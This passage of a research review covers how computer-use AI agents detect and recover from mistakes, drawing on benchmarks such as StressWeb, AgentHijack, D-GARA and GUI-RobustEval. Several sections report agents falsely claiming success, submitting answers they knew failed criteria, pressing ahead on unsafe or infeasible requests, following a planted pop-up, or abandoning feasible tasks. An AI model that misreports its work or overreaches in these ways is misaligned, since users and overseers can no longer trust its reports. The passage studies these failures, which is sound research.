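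Several features of the test favoured the rules. Lee and colleagues created errors by changing a detail of the instruction so that a correct run no longer matched it, which produces clearer mismatches than many real mistakes do. The result of 13 assumes that a suitable store of conditions already exists. VeriSafe Agent also gives the agent its rules as a checklist from the start. In one failed task, the agent kept switching an upvote on and off, and it succeeded once the checklist showed what remained to be done. Some of the rescued tasks may therefore have succeeded more because of better instructions than because of error detection. The test also covered only 15 tasks with a 2024 model, so it doesn't show that reflection never works, and ColorAgent and BacktrackAgent both gained from it.

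The bigger weakness is that someone has to tell the system what an app's states mean. Lee and colleagues estimate that this takes the app's developer five to ten lines of code per state. They had no access to the source code of the commercial apps in their test, so they labelled the screens by hand. An agent working on arbitrary desktop software would have neither the developer's code nor the hand-made labels. The strict check also runs only when the agent marks an action as critical, so a purchase the agent fails to recognise as critical could go through without it. One wrong condition in the translated rule can also block a task that the agent would have completed.

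The rules would partly protect the toner order. In the published syntax, each condition compares a value in the app with a constant from the instruction. A rule could therefore require "Year = 2025" and stop the order until the agent had opened the right tab. It couldn't require "Quantity = 60", because the user never mentioned 60, so an agent that opened the right tab but misread the number would pass.

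### Why new evidence helps more than a second look

A check is more useful the less its errors overlap with the agent's. Suppose an agent misreads 5 tab labels in every 100. If the same model looks at the same screenshots again, it may well misread 4 of those 5, because whatever made the labels hard to read is still there. A different kind of check, such as getting the open tab's name from the spreadsheet program, might have its own faults and miss one error in five. If those faults are unrelated to the agent's, it would miss only 1 of the 5 misreadings, compared with 4 for the second look.

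An experiment by Wu and colleagues comes close to testing this. For some datasets they had no record of the page that an action would lead to, so they gave the judger and the reflector the old page with the intended click marked on it. To measure the effect of this substitution, they also tried it on Mobile3M, where the real next page was available. Backtracking raised the success rate by 0.7 points with the marked-up page and by 5.65 points with the real one. The roles were the same in both cases, so most of the benefit came from seeing the new page and little from reconsidering the action.

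Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated each check several times and took a majority vote. Voting brought VeriSafe Agent to 96% accuracy on 50 instructions, and to 100% with the stored conditions. Reflection stayed less accurate because its verdicts varied little between attempts, so voting mostly repeated the same errors. VeriSafe Agent's translations into rules did vary, so voting could filter out the occasional bad one.

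Most of the systems here fall between these cases, because the checker gets a new screenshot but usually shares the agent's reading of the task. In VLAA-GUI, the same model acts as the agent and judges whether the task is finished. Han and colleagues cite earlier work that found an "agreement bias" in such judges, which makes them too ready to accept the agent's account. VLAA-GUI partly compensates by requiring visible evidence, which can force the agent to open the folder or the sent-mail list and look at something it has not yet seen.

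### Running several attempts and keeping the best

The agent can instead attempt the whole task several times on separate copies of the machine and have a judge pick the best result, rather than repair its mistakes. Agent S3, a framework for desktop agents, uses this method, called "behaviour best-of-N", where N is the number of attempts.

Running an agent several times and having a judge pick the best run helps more when failures vary randomly between runs. Han and colleagues list Agent S3 with GPT-5 at 62.6% on OSWorld-Verified. If that were its chance of success on every task in a single run, at least one of three runs would succeed on about 95% of tasks. If it always succeeded on the same 62.6% of tasks and always failed on the rest, extra runs would add nothing. Real agents fall between these extremes, and the judge also has to recognise the successful run. Three runs cost about three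 times as much as one, before any judging.

Comparing runs can expose errors that a check inside one run would miss. If the agent orders 60 cartridges in two runs and 40 in a third, the disagreement is a warning, even though each order form looks fine on its own. But the agent may make the same mistake in all three runs, and then their agreement is misleading.

The method also works only if the attempts have no lasting effect. Researchers can run each attempt on a copy of a test machine and then discard the copy. On a live supplier's website, three attempts at the toner task would place three orders, and choosing the best one would not cancel the other two. The agent could stop each attempt just before the purchase and compare the baskets, but only if it recognises the last reversible step and the rest of the task can wait. It would then have to place the order and forward the supplier's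 confirmation without other attempts to compare against.

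## Failed page loads, clicks that do nothing and dead ends

Sometimes an agent chooses the right action and the software doesn't respond. A page stops loading, a click does nothing, or a pop-up covers the form. The agent makes a mistake only if it assumes the action worked and carries on, for example by typing an address into a form that never opened. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of why agents fail, lists this mistaken assumption alongside choosing a wrong action when the screen shows enough to choose the right one.

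Repeating an action may fix the problem if the action failed to register, but not if the decision behind it was wrong. Suppose the agent clicks "Place order" for 60 toner cartridges and the page doesn't change. The click may have missed the button, the site may be slow, or the order may have gone through without a confirmation. Clicking again helps if the click missed, but buys another 60 cartridges if the order went through. The screenshot looks the same either way, so the agent needs other evidence, such as the list of recent orders.

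### Predicting what a click will do

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, trained phone agents to catch actions that have no effect. At every step, their agent, VeriGUI, writes its reasoning, a verdict on the last action, the next action, and the effect it expects from that action. At the following step, it bases its verdict on a comparison of the new screenshot with the expected effect. VeriGUI does all of this with a single model, while Mobile-Agent-v3 uses a separate Reflector to make a similar comparison.

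In one case, the agent taps "Add to Cart" and expects a confirmation, but the product page stays on the screen. It labels the result "no change", suspects that the tap missed the edge of the button, and taps 20 pixels higher, which works. The comparison model taps the same spot ten times and fails. In another case, the agent waits five seconds for a relaxation track to start playing, concludes that the app won't load it unprompted, and types the title into the search bar.

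Training an agent on live phones is slow and can take dozens of emulators, so Zhang and colleagues used recorded runs. They assumed that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. To stage a failure, they paired the screenshot from before a step with a history in which the agent had just taken a faulty action. GPT-4o generated these actions, most often slightly misplaced taps. The agent learned to answer "no change" and correct the action. Staged failures made up 30% of the examples, and the rest were successful steps.

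Reinforcement learning followed. The model gave six answers to each example, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The score was

R = R(action) + 0.5 × R(effect) + 0.5 × R(verdict)

The action scores +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. If the action is right, the predicted effect also scores up to 1 for accuracy. A correct verdict on whether the action succeeded scores +1. Wrongly reporting a failure scores −0.5, and wrongly claiming success scores −2.

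These unequal penalties favour caution. Let *q* be the model's estimate of the chance that its last action failed. Reporting failure earns *q* − 0.5(1 − *q*) on average, and reporting success earns (1 − *q*) − 2*q*. The two are equal at *q* = 1/3, so the model does best to report a failure whenever it puts *q* above one-third. With equal penalties, the threshold would be one-half.

Zhang and colleagues then staged failures in recordings kept out of training. They counted how often each model repeated the failed action and how often it took the correct action from the recording. The last column gives each model's accuracy on ordinary steps.

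| Model | Repeated the failed action | Correct action after a failure | Correct action on ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0% | 21.9% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4% | 45.5% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.5% | 34.1% | 42.8% |
| VeriGUI-7B (trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 15.6% | 52.5% | 51.1% |

VeriGUI recovered most often, but the comparison with GPT-5.1 is misleading. GPT-5.1 repeated itself least and was almost as accurate after a failure as on any other step. Its recovery score was low mostly because it had trouble tapping the right place on the screen. The test also counts sensible alternative routes as failures, and VeriGUI had an advantage because it had trained on failures staged in the same way.

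The training stages of a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version provide better evidence. Training on successful steps alone raised its accuracy on ordinary steps from 31.2% to 42.6% but lowered its recovery rate from 35.0% to 29.7%. Flawless examples evidently teach a model to act well but not what to do when an action fails. When the training data included staged failures, ordinary accuracy was about the same, at 41.7%, and recovery reached 45.5%. Reinforcement learning raised recovery to 51.1%.

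On AndroidWorld, which uses live apps and no staged failures, VeriGUI-7B completed 25.1% of tasks, compared with 14.9% for the Qwen model it was built on. Some of that gain must come from better ordinary steps. Checking each step did little for long tasks. In simulated runs, the smaller version completed 33.3% of tasks with up to four steps but only 5.6% of those with nine or more. The training covers only failures that leave the screen unchanged, so the model gets no practice with crashes, half-loaded pages or taps that open the wrong screen.

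### Breaking the software on purpose

For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks and introduced one kind of problem at a time. In one condition, clicks and text entries failed at random 35% of the time. In another, pop-ups interrupted the task. In two more, some buttons needed a double click because a single click only selected them, and only one of the two conditions displayed a notice about this. The agents saw screenshots and the page's code, and had 100 steps. Each agent's score was the share of checkpoints it passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field.

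| Condition | Average of eight models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 53.9% | 55.0% | 55.5% |
| Random failures | 46.1% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 42.3% | 39.8% |
| Double click, with notice | 31.3% | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| Double click, no notice | 26.2% | 28.9% | 23.4% |

Graduate students passed every checkpoint in every condition. Under random failures, their average rose from 7.0 steps to 10.3. Repeating each failed action would produce about that increase, since an action that works 65% of the time takes 1.5 tries on average. The models already used about 62 steps on the undisturbed sites. Repeating failed actions would have raised that to about 95, so some probably missed checkpoints because they reached the step limit, not because they failed to notice the failures.

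The double-click conditions are harder because the click has a visible effect, but not the intended one. Repeating the same click never helps. Even when the page explained the rule, the average was only five points higher, so discovering the rule was a small part of the difficulty. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may adapt better.

StressWeb does not test pages that fail to load. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) created such failures by placing a program between the agent and the website to delay or replace the site's responses. It tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on three sets of web tasks. On 660 WebArena tasks, success fell from 12.4% to 3.7% with network errors and to 5.3% with server errors. The agent quit after about 3 steps per task instead of 12.6, often declaring the task infeasible when a person would have reloaded the page.

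Telling the agent to reload after an error raised success to 7.1% and 9.0%. On REAL, a set of 112 tasks on copies of well-known sites, the same advice didn't help with network errors: the agent took an average of 19 steps instead of 6 and completed four tasks instead of five. The result on the third set, WebVoyager, is uncertain because the paper's table shows the advice restoring almost all of the lost success, while its text gives a gain of only 0.25% for server errors.

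Kara and colleagues also delayed the scripts that make buttons work, so pages looked nearly finished before their buttons worked. Agents that controlled the browser through the program Playwright did noticeably worse once the delay exceeded 5 seconds. An agent that used Selenium instead did worse only beyond 30 seconds. The agents worked on different sites, which may explain some of the difference, but the results suggest that the software around the model partly determines whether a slow page makes the agent fail.

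*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu et al., 2026) applied nine disturbances to OSWorld's desktop tasks. The best existing agent tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.2% of the undisturbed tasks, 10.3% with pop-ups and 10.5% when a login check blocked the way. When the network connection was lost, agents kept trying anyway, and UI-TARS's score fell only to 22.0%, presumably because many of the tasks don't need the internet.

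Sun and colleagues also describe agents mistaking changes they had not caused for results of their own actions. When the researchers minimised a program, the agent attributed the window's disappearance to its own previous action. An agent that only checks whether the screen has changed would accept an unrelated notification as proof that its click had worked.

The proposed remedy adds an "onlooker", a model that inspects the machine before the task starts and describes each change as the task runs. Together with extra training, this raised success to 21.5% with pop-ups and 20.2% with login checks. However, the training used 128 tasks from the same test. The onlooker also requests a fresh setup when it finds a fault at the start, which a researcher can provide, but a user who faces a password prompt cannot simply reset the machine.

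### Seeing what changed

All these checks require a model to work out what happened between screenshots. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tests this without running an agent. Its 2,013 test items come from recordings of people doing office work on Linux. In 463 items, the model has to put three shuffled screenshots in order. In the other 1,550, it sees the screen just before and just after one action and has to identify the action.

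Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest at ordering three screenshots from the same recording, with 65.1% of 358 items correct. Random guessing would score about 8%, because the model also isn't told whether all three belong together. In the remaining 105 ordering items, one screenshot came from a different recording, as when an agent looks at the wrong version of a file. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the stray screenshot in 97.1% of these items but got the whole answer right in only 51.4%. When it identified the stray, it therefore put the other two in the right order only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More reasoning effort changed the models' scores by at most 4.5 points.

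Models recognised clicks well. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed clicks and false ones. It scored 0.66 for keyboard commands and named the exact keys in 46.4% of cases. Keyboard commands can change very little on screen. After Ctrl+S, for example, the only visible change may be a single character in the title bar.

The screenshot-ordering result is weaker evidence about recovery than it looks. A working agent sees its screenshots in order and knows which action it sent, which may be why Claude Opus 4.8 scores 82.3% on OSWorld but orders shuffled screenshots so poorly. Pillai and colleagues also discarded pairs in which the action's effect was unclear, keeping 1,550 of 2,732. This makes the answers reliable but removes the slow pages and ineffective clicks that an agent most needs to recognise.

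### When to try again and when to stop

When a button doesn't respond, an agent has to decide how many times to click it again. Suppose the button is equally likely to be permanently broken or just unreliable, failing 35% of the time as in StressWeb. After one failed click, the chance that it is just unreliable is 0.35/1.35, or 26%. After three, it is 4%. It is therefore reasonable to retry once or twice but not ten times, which supports fixed limits like the one in VLAA-GUI's Loop Breaker.

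Agents often go past any such limit. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, models immediately repeated a failed action in between 11.0% of cases (GPT-5.1) and 43.3% (the open model OS-Atlas-7B). They also cite a 2026 test of phone agents in which 72.3% of failures across 1,265 runs were time-outs from repeated, ineffective actions. That figure probably overstates looping as a cause, because an agent stuck for another reason may also repeat itself until time runs out.

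When a task has no solution, the agent should stop and report it. Pillai and colleagues cite BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 desktop tasks on which agents carried on in 60–90% of the cases where the request was ambiguous, unsafe or infeasible. The range doesn't show how often they carried on when the request was only infeasible. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake on WebArena, giving up on many feasible tasks.

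An agent can also create its own dead end and then mistake it for an impossible task. Kara and colleagues showed GPT-4o a pop-up offering free bitcoin during the 112 REAL tasks. It clicked the offer in 109 of them, which took it to an unrelated prank site. In 88 tasks, it reported only later that the task was infeasible, although its own click had caused the problem. Some agents noticed that they were on a fake site and tried to leave, but usually ended up on another wrong site. Others carried on where they were, including one that searched the prank site for a laptop.

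Many runs end with the agent falsely claiming success. Bai and colleagues compared how many tasks agents said they had completed with how many they had actually completed. The agents overclaimed even on undisturbed sites. When buttons needed a double click, they claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found the agents' "done" signal unreliable in *D-GARA*, a test that interrupts Android apps with crashes, lost Wi-Fi and permission requests. Small models sometimes failed to send the signal after finishing, while larger ones sometimes sent it too early. Chen and colleagues therefore check the state of the app after every action and count a premature "done" as a failure. Ordinary users have no such check. An office can place a toner order again if the agent reports that it failed, but may not discover a false report of success until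 the printer runs out of toner.

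## What reasoning training does for recovery

In January 2025, OpenAI introduced its Computer-Using Agent, which combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning. OpenAI claimed that the agent could "adaptively self-correct when challenges arise". Anthropic had made a similar claim about its own model three months earlier.

OpenAI reported how often the agent finished tasks. It completed 38.1% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 22.0% for the best earlier agent, and it did better when allowed more steps. The extra steps may have let it fix mistakes, or they may only have given it time to finish longer tasks. OpenAI also published results from ten trials each of a handful of requests. The agent entered a shopping list in a to-do app every time, but it formatted a text correctly in a web editor only four times. OpenAI noted that unfamiliar interfaces often led to a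 lot of trial and error. That implies the agent noticed some of its failures, but OpenAI did not count how many it repaired or test a version of the agent without the reasoning training.

### How a reward for the result can teach repair

An agent that learns from demonstrations copies what a person did at each step, and most demonstrations contain no mistakes. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself, a program or model scores the end result, and training makes the choices in successful runs more likely. Because these runs contain the agent's own mistakes, it can learn how to recover from them without anyone labeling the mistakes or demonstrating the repairs.

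Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *ARPO*, trained the 7-billion-parameter agent UI-TARS-1.5 in this way on live OSWorld desktops. The agent makes eight runs at each task. A run scores 1 if OSWorld's checker accepts the result and 0 if it doesn't, with a penalty for commands the software can't read. Training then turns each run's score *s* into an "advantage":

A = (s − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. The same advantage applies to everything the agent wrote and did during the run. A positive advantage makes those choices more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

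One OSWorld task is to turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript. Suppose the agent clicks the superscript button in all eight runs. In two of them, it sees the raised 2, presses Ctrl+Z and picks the right button. In the other six, it declares the task finished. The mean score is 0.25, so the two repaired runs get an advantage of +1.73 and the six failures get −0.58. Training then makes the agent more likely to press Ctrl+Z when it sees a raised 2, and less likely to declare the task finished. The wrong click occurs in all eight runs, so its positive and negative advantages roughly cancel out. If the agent had clicked the right button in some runs and succeeded more often in those, training would also have made the wrong click less likely.

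The same reward can therefore lower the error rate *p* and raise the repair rate *r*, so a better score after training isn't enough to tell which of them changed.

Training can reinforce a repair only if the agent already makes it occasionally. It also needs accurate scores for the agent's runs. OSWorld has programs that check the results, but most open-ended web tasks don't. According to ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), UI-TARS-2 scores its own training runs on such tasks, using the text history and the last five screenshots. On 300 runs that people had labelled, its judgements rated 83.8 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed successes and false ones. It accepted a relatively high share of the failed runs. ByteDance argues that this does little harm, since even a failed run contains many correct steps that deserve a reward.

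That argument is weaker for recovery. A run with an unrepaired hidden error looks successful at the end, so a judge is likely to accept it. If the toner agent never went back to the 2025 tab, the last five screenshots might show only an order confirmation. If the judge accepted that run, the reward would train the agent to continue without fixing such errors.

### Why the lesson comes slowly in long tasks

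If all eight runs fail, every score equals the mean and the agent learns nothing from them. At the 4% success rate calculated earlier for 318-step tasks without repairs, all eight runs would fail in about 72% of groups.

Lu, Zhong and colleagues worked around this problem by training only on 128 tasks that the agent had completed at least once in 16 tries. They also stored successful runs, and when every run in a group failed, they replaced one with a stored success for the same task. The average score at the end of training was 0.75 with stored runs and 0.65 without them. Choosing tasks this way leaves out the hardest ones, and a stored success may contain no mistakes for the agent to repair.

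When a long run does succeed, the reward doesn't show which steps mattered. Suppose the toner agent corrects its order at step 45 of 318. With a 1% risk of an error at each step and no further repairs, it has only a 6% chance of getting through the other 273 steps, so 94% of runs with the correct repair still score 0. Repairing raises the average score, because a run that leaves the error in place always fails. But the agent needs many runs to learn this, and live desktops are slow. Even with 256 desktops running in parallel, ARPO took about 1.2 hours for one pass through the training tasks, and its model could take in at most 15 screenshots per run.

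In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained web agents based on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, limiting each attempt at a task to 5, 10 or 20 steps and training only on successful attempts. The agent limited to 5 steps learned quickly but then got worse, and it often stopped too early. The agent limited to 20 steps learned much more slowly. At first it tended to overvalue going back and clicking random links, so it picked up a habit of backtracking before it learned when backtracking helps.

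A method called TTI (test-time interaction) starts training with a limit of 10 steps and later raises it to 30. On WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites, the agent completed 55.8% of the tasks before training. Training with a 30-step limit from the start lowered this to 45.2%, while TTI raised it to 64.8%.

ByteDance instead trained a second model to estimate, at each point in a run, how much reward the run will earn. If the estimate rises when the agent presses Ctrl+Z, that step can get credit even if the run later fails for another reason. In ByteDance's preliminary tests, this method clearly outperformed comparing runs within a group. But it depends on good estimates, and in early experiments the estimates were often lower for runs that earned more, so ByteDance had to train the second model separately before using it.

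### What the trained agents gained

All of the figures below measure total success. None measures how often an agent repaired a mistake.

| Agent and test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| ARPO: all of OSWorld | 23.5% | 29.9% |
| ARPO: 32 tasks used in training | 43.8% | 81.3% |
| ARPO: 96 tasks not used in training | 55.2% | 56.3% |
| UI-TARS-2: OSWorld | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| UI-TARS-2: AndroidWorld | 64.6% | 73.3% |
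| TTI: WebArena | 18.3% | 26.1% |

ARPO's score on all of OSWorld includes the 128 tasks it had trained on. The next two rows come from a separate experiment in which Lu, Zhong and colleagues trained on 32 of those tasks and held back the other 96. After training, the agent solved only one more of the 96 held-back tasks. A general habit of checking and undoing should have helped on those tasks too, so most of what the agent learned was apparently specific to its training tasks, although 32 tasks may be too few to teach a general habit.

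The paper's evidence of self-correction is one run of the "H2O" task, in which the trained agent clicked the superscript button, noticed the mistake and pressed Ctrl+Z. Success on this task rose from 25% to 62.5%. If each rate came from eight runs, as in training, successes would have risen from two to five, which could easily be chance. The agent may also have learned to click the right button more often.

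UI-TARS-2 did most of its general training in web browsers but also improved on desktops and phones, so it must have learned something general. It is less clear that it learned to recover from mistakes. As its rewards rose, it needed fewer steps for general web tasks and wrote less reasoning at each step. This suggests fewer mistakes and detours more than extra repairs, although quicker repairs would also shorten runs. Like OpenAI's agent, UI-TARS-2 scored higher on OSWorld when it was allowed more steps.

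Shen and colleagues came closest to observing recovery by counting how often the agent went back a page or started a new web search. As the step limit rose, the agent did both more often and succeeded more often. In one run, the agent had to find the baking temperature in a well-reviewed apple pie recipe. A pop-up it couldn't close blocked the first recipe, and the second gave no temperature. The agent then returned to the list and found a recipe that met every condition. Earlier in training, it had kept retrying the first recipe it found.

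However, going back doesn't always fix the mistake. When an action failed, the trained agent sometimes returned to the search engine repeatedly instead of solving the problem on the current site. On GitHub tasks, its success rate fell from 54.8% before training to 45.2% after. Shen and colleagues attribute results like this partly to the agent searching elsewhere when it could have used the site's own filters.

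### Longer thinking and more steps

Before training any agents, Shen and colleagues compared ways of using extra computation with the same Gemma model on 62 WebArena tasks, with a limit of 30 steps. The model completed 14.8% of the tasks when it chose actions directly and 23.8% when it wrote some reasoning first.

One version of the experiment made the model think longer by prompting it to wait and think again, up to four times per step. The model changed its action only 15% of the time, mostly to reorder subtasks and seldom to correct an error, and success levelled off at about 26%. In another version, the model did not think longer at each step, but it was told to check again whenever it declared a task finished. It changed its action about 25% of the time, and success reached at least 28%. In one case, the agent had stopped after finding the right address in an address book. When it checked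 again, it noticed that the task was to change the address and resumed work.

Shen and colleagues explain that longer thinking only reorganises what the agent already knows, while another step can give it new information. This fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that most of the benefit of backtracking came from seeing the new page. But the gap between 26% and 28% is little more than one task out of 62. The two methods also intervened at different moments, and the end of a task is a good time to catch an agent that stops too early. Gemma also had not been through reasoning training, so these results are about prompting it to think longer, which may work less well than training a model to do so.

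### Past errors in the context

More controlled evidence comes from text-only tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

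The models made more new mistakes when the record contained more wrong answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the record was correct, so its length alone did not cause their errors. But even these models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers grew. Sinha and colleagues call this effect "self-conditioning". It happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of text, and after a record full of errors, another error is likely.

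The accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also deleted their old reasoning after each turn, which may have made each new turn more independent of earlier ones. Deleting old turns also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation and suggests that training may not fully explain the result.

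Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its total correctly, whether or not the previous total was right. In terms of the earlier formula, the result suggests that reasoning training stops one mistake from raising *p* for later steps. The experiment didn't measure *r*, so it doesn't show that these models repair mistakes.

### Errors in the model's own output

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models miss their errors because they can't recognise them or because the errors are in their own output. He placed the same wrong answer or faulty solution either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. He then calculated the "blind spot":

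blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply rather than made by the user. For example, a drop from 80% to 28% is a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, while reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

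Tsui also compared related models with and without reasoning. For the models without it, he added the word "Wait" directly after the error in some tests. The table shows how often each model reached the right answer despite an error in its own reply.

| Model pair | Without reasoning | Without reasoning, plus "Wait" | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
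| phi-4 and phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, reasoning off and on | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

A single word produced most of the improvement, so the models without reasoning could already correct these errors but rarely started to. Tsui traces this to their training data. In the ordinary conversation datasets he examined, the typical answer contained no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". The typical answer contained 30 such words in one large dataset written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reinforcement learning may therefore matter partly because it produces examples of self-correction that other models can learn to imitate.

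These errors were planted. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as a user's errors. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, so the large blind spot for planted errors is not an estimate of how often models overlook mistakes they could fix.

### Whether the text results carry over to screenshots

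The effect of "Wait" did not carry over well to web agents. Tsui found that it nearly closed the gap between models with and without reasoning, but Shen and colleagues found that a similar instruction rarely led Gemma to correct anything during web tasks. One likely reason is that Tsui knew where the error was and put the word right after it, while Shen and colleagues gave the instruction at every step, and most steps contained no error. A text problem also contains everything the model needs to solve it, while a web agent may first have to open another page.

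As with the earlier findings on self-correction, the blind spot probably matters most for hidden errors. A screenshot that reveals a misclick resembles an error in a user's message. But after the toner agent reads 40 from the wrong tab, the number keeps appearing in its own reasoning, which is close to the condition in which models did worst in Tsui's tests. Tsui suggests passing one model's output to another as outside input, which is roughly what separate checkers such as Mobile-Agent-v3's Reflector do.

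Agents show behaviour that resembles self-conditioning, such as typing the same text twice into an inactive box. Sinha and colleagues read published descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled it. However, their categories were broad and included inefficient plans and misjudged progress. They also acknowledge that deciding which steps in such tasks are correct is a matter of judgement.

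The protection that reasoning gave Qwen3 may be weaker on a desktop. If the protection came partly from deleting old reasoning, agents that keep theirs, as Anthropic recommends for its newest models, would lose some of it. Deleting more of the record isn't a good solution. Sinha and colleagues could safely hide old answers in the adding task, but the toner agent may need its record of step 12 to find out where the 40 came from.

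### When more reasoning does not help

Reasoning models can make mistakes when they check their own work. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total at each turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved. They overthought the problem and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while recalculating. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context and accuracy then fell sharply. Shen and colleagues found that repeatedly prompting the web agent to check its answer sometimes led it to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

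An agent can also reason about an answer and still fail to check or correct it. In one example from Shen and colleagues, an agent estimated that a drive would take about 30 minutes. When told to check, it reasoned that this was plausible in typical traffic and kept its answer without looking anything up. In another, an agent trained with TTI had to find a code repository from 2022. It found one from 2021, wrote that this did not meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway. Shen and colleagues think longer reasoning at each step might prevent the second kind of failure, so they don't treat their results as evidence against reasoning. These are single examples and don't show how often such failures happen.

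A direct test would run the same computer-use agent through takeover tests with and without reasoning training. OpenAI's announcement, ARPO, the UI-TARS-2 report and *Thinking vs. Doing* don't include this comparison. Such a test would need to measure repair as well as awareness. In takeover tests by Bu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 noticed errors in about 34% of cases both when it worked alone and when it planned actions for Jedi-7B, a second model that located the targets on the screen, but the pair completed far more of the tasks than GPT-5.1 alone.

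## Tests of 2026 that start from an agent's own mistakes

In 2025, *Recovery-Bench* ran takeover tests on agents that type commands, giving them the machines and action histories from failed terminal runs. GPT-5 lagged on fresh tasks but did significantly better when it took over a failed run, which suggests that the ability to recover is partly separate from ordinary skill.

Two 2026 tests of agents that work from a screen also start from the agent's own mistakes. GUI-RobustEval, which Bu and colleagues published in May, uses short tasks from OSWorld. CUA-Recovery, which Hu and colleagues published in October, uses much longer tasks that run through several applications.

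### Twelve agents' mistakes on OSWorld

Bu and colleagues started from about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents. Human experts located the root-cause steps and labeled each with one or more of 11 error types. The finished test has 1,216 cases, at takeover depths of 0, 1, 3 and 5.

In one of the failed runs, the task was to record a computer's processor use for 30 seconds and save the results on the Desktop. The agent typed a working command but gave only a file name, without a folder, so the terminal saved the file in the user's home folder and showed no error message. An agent that takes over a run like this receives the record of earlier steps, rewritten in the new agent's format. It can continue until the run reaches 50 steps, including the replayed ones.

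The table shows the share of cases that existing agents completed, averaged over three runs. The drop is the relative fall from depth 0 to depth 5, recalculated from the scores.

| Agent | Error awareness | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 33.9% | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 52% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 48% |
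| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 39% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0% | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 41% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 46.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% | 53% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 43% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9% | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 64% |

The paper reports a 53% drop for OpenCUA-32B, but the model's scores of 45.5% and 25.9% give a relative drop of 43%. The corrected figure makes it about as fragile as UI-TARS, rather than as fragile as the smaller OpenCUA model.

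Success falls with depth for every agent, apart from a small rise for GUI-Owl between depths 3 and 5. Bu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the machine drifts further from the goal and the record of wrong steps misleads the agent's next decisions. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the paper defines depth 0 in two ways. In its description of the test, the program replays the root-cause step and then the next *d* steps, so at depth 0 the agent takes over just after the mistake. But in its description of the experiments, depth 0 contains only steps that experts have verified as correct, so the agent takes over just before the mistake and has nothing to repair.

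A worked example in the conference slides by Bu and colleagues seems to fit the second definition, although the slides give the first. A user wants Chrome to stop opening funbrain.com at startup. The original agent chose a correct setting, then changed it and went through unrelated menus for appearance and search engines. The slides show five wrong steps before the handover and label the case "depth 5". If changing the setting was the root cause, only four of those steps came after it.

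Measuring the drop from depth 1 avoids the problem, since the agent has certainly inherited a mistake by then. The agents in the table lose 27% (Qwen3-VL-Plus) to 37% (OpenCUA-7B) of their depth-1 success by depth 5. These drops are still large, but they vary much less between agents than the published drops do.

### Which mistakes are hardest to repair

Bu and colleagues also report success by type of mistake, averaged over five leading agents.

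| Type of mistake | Success after takeover |
|---|---|
| Typing the wrong text | 45.4% |
| Choosing the wrong button or menu item | 43.1% |
| An action that changes nothing | 42.6% |
| Aiming at the right target but missing it | 35.2% |
| Skipping a necessary step | 28.6% |
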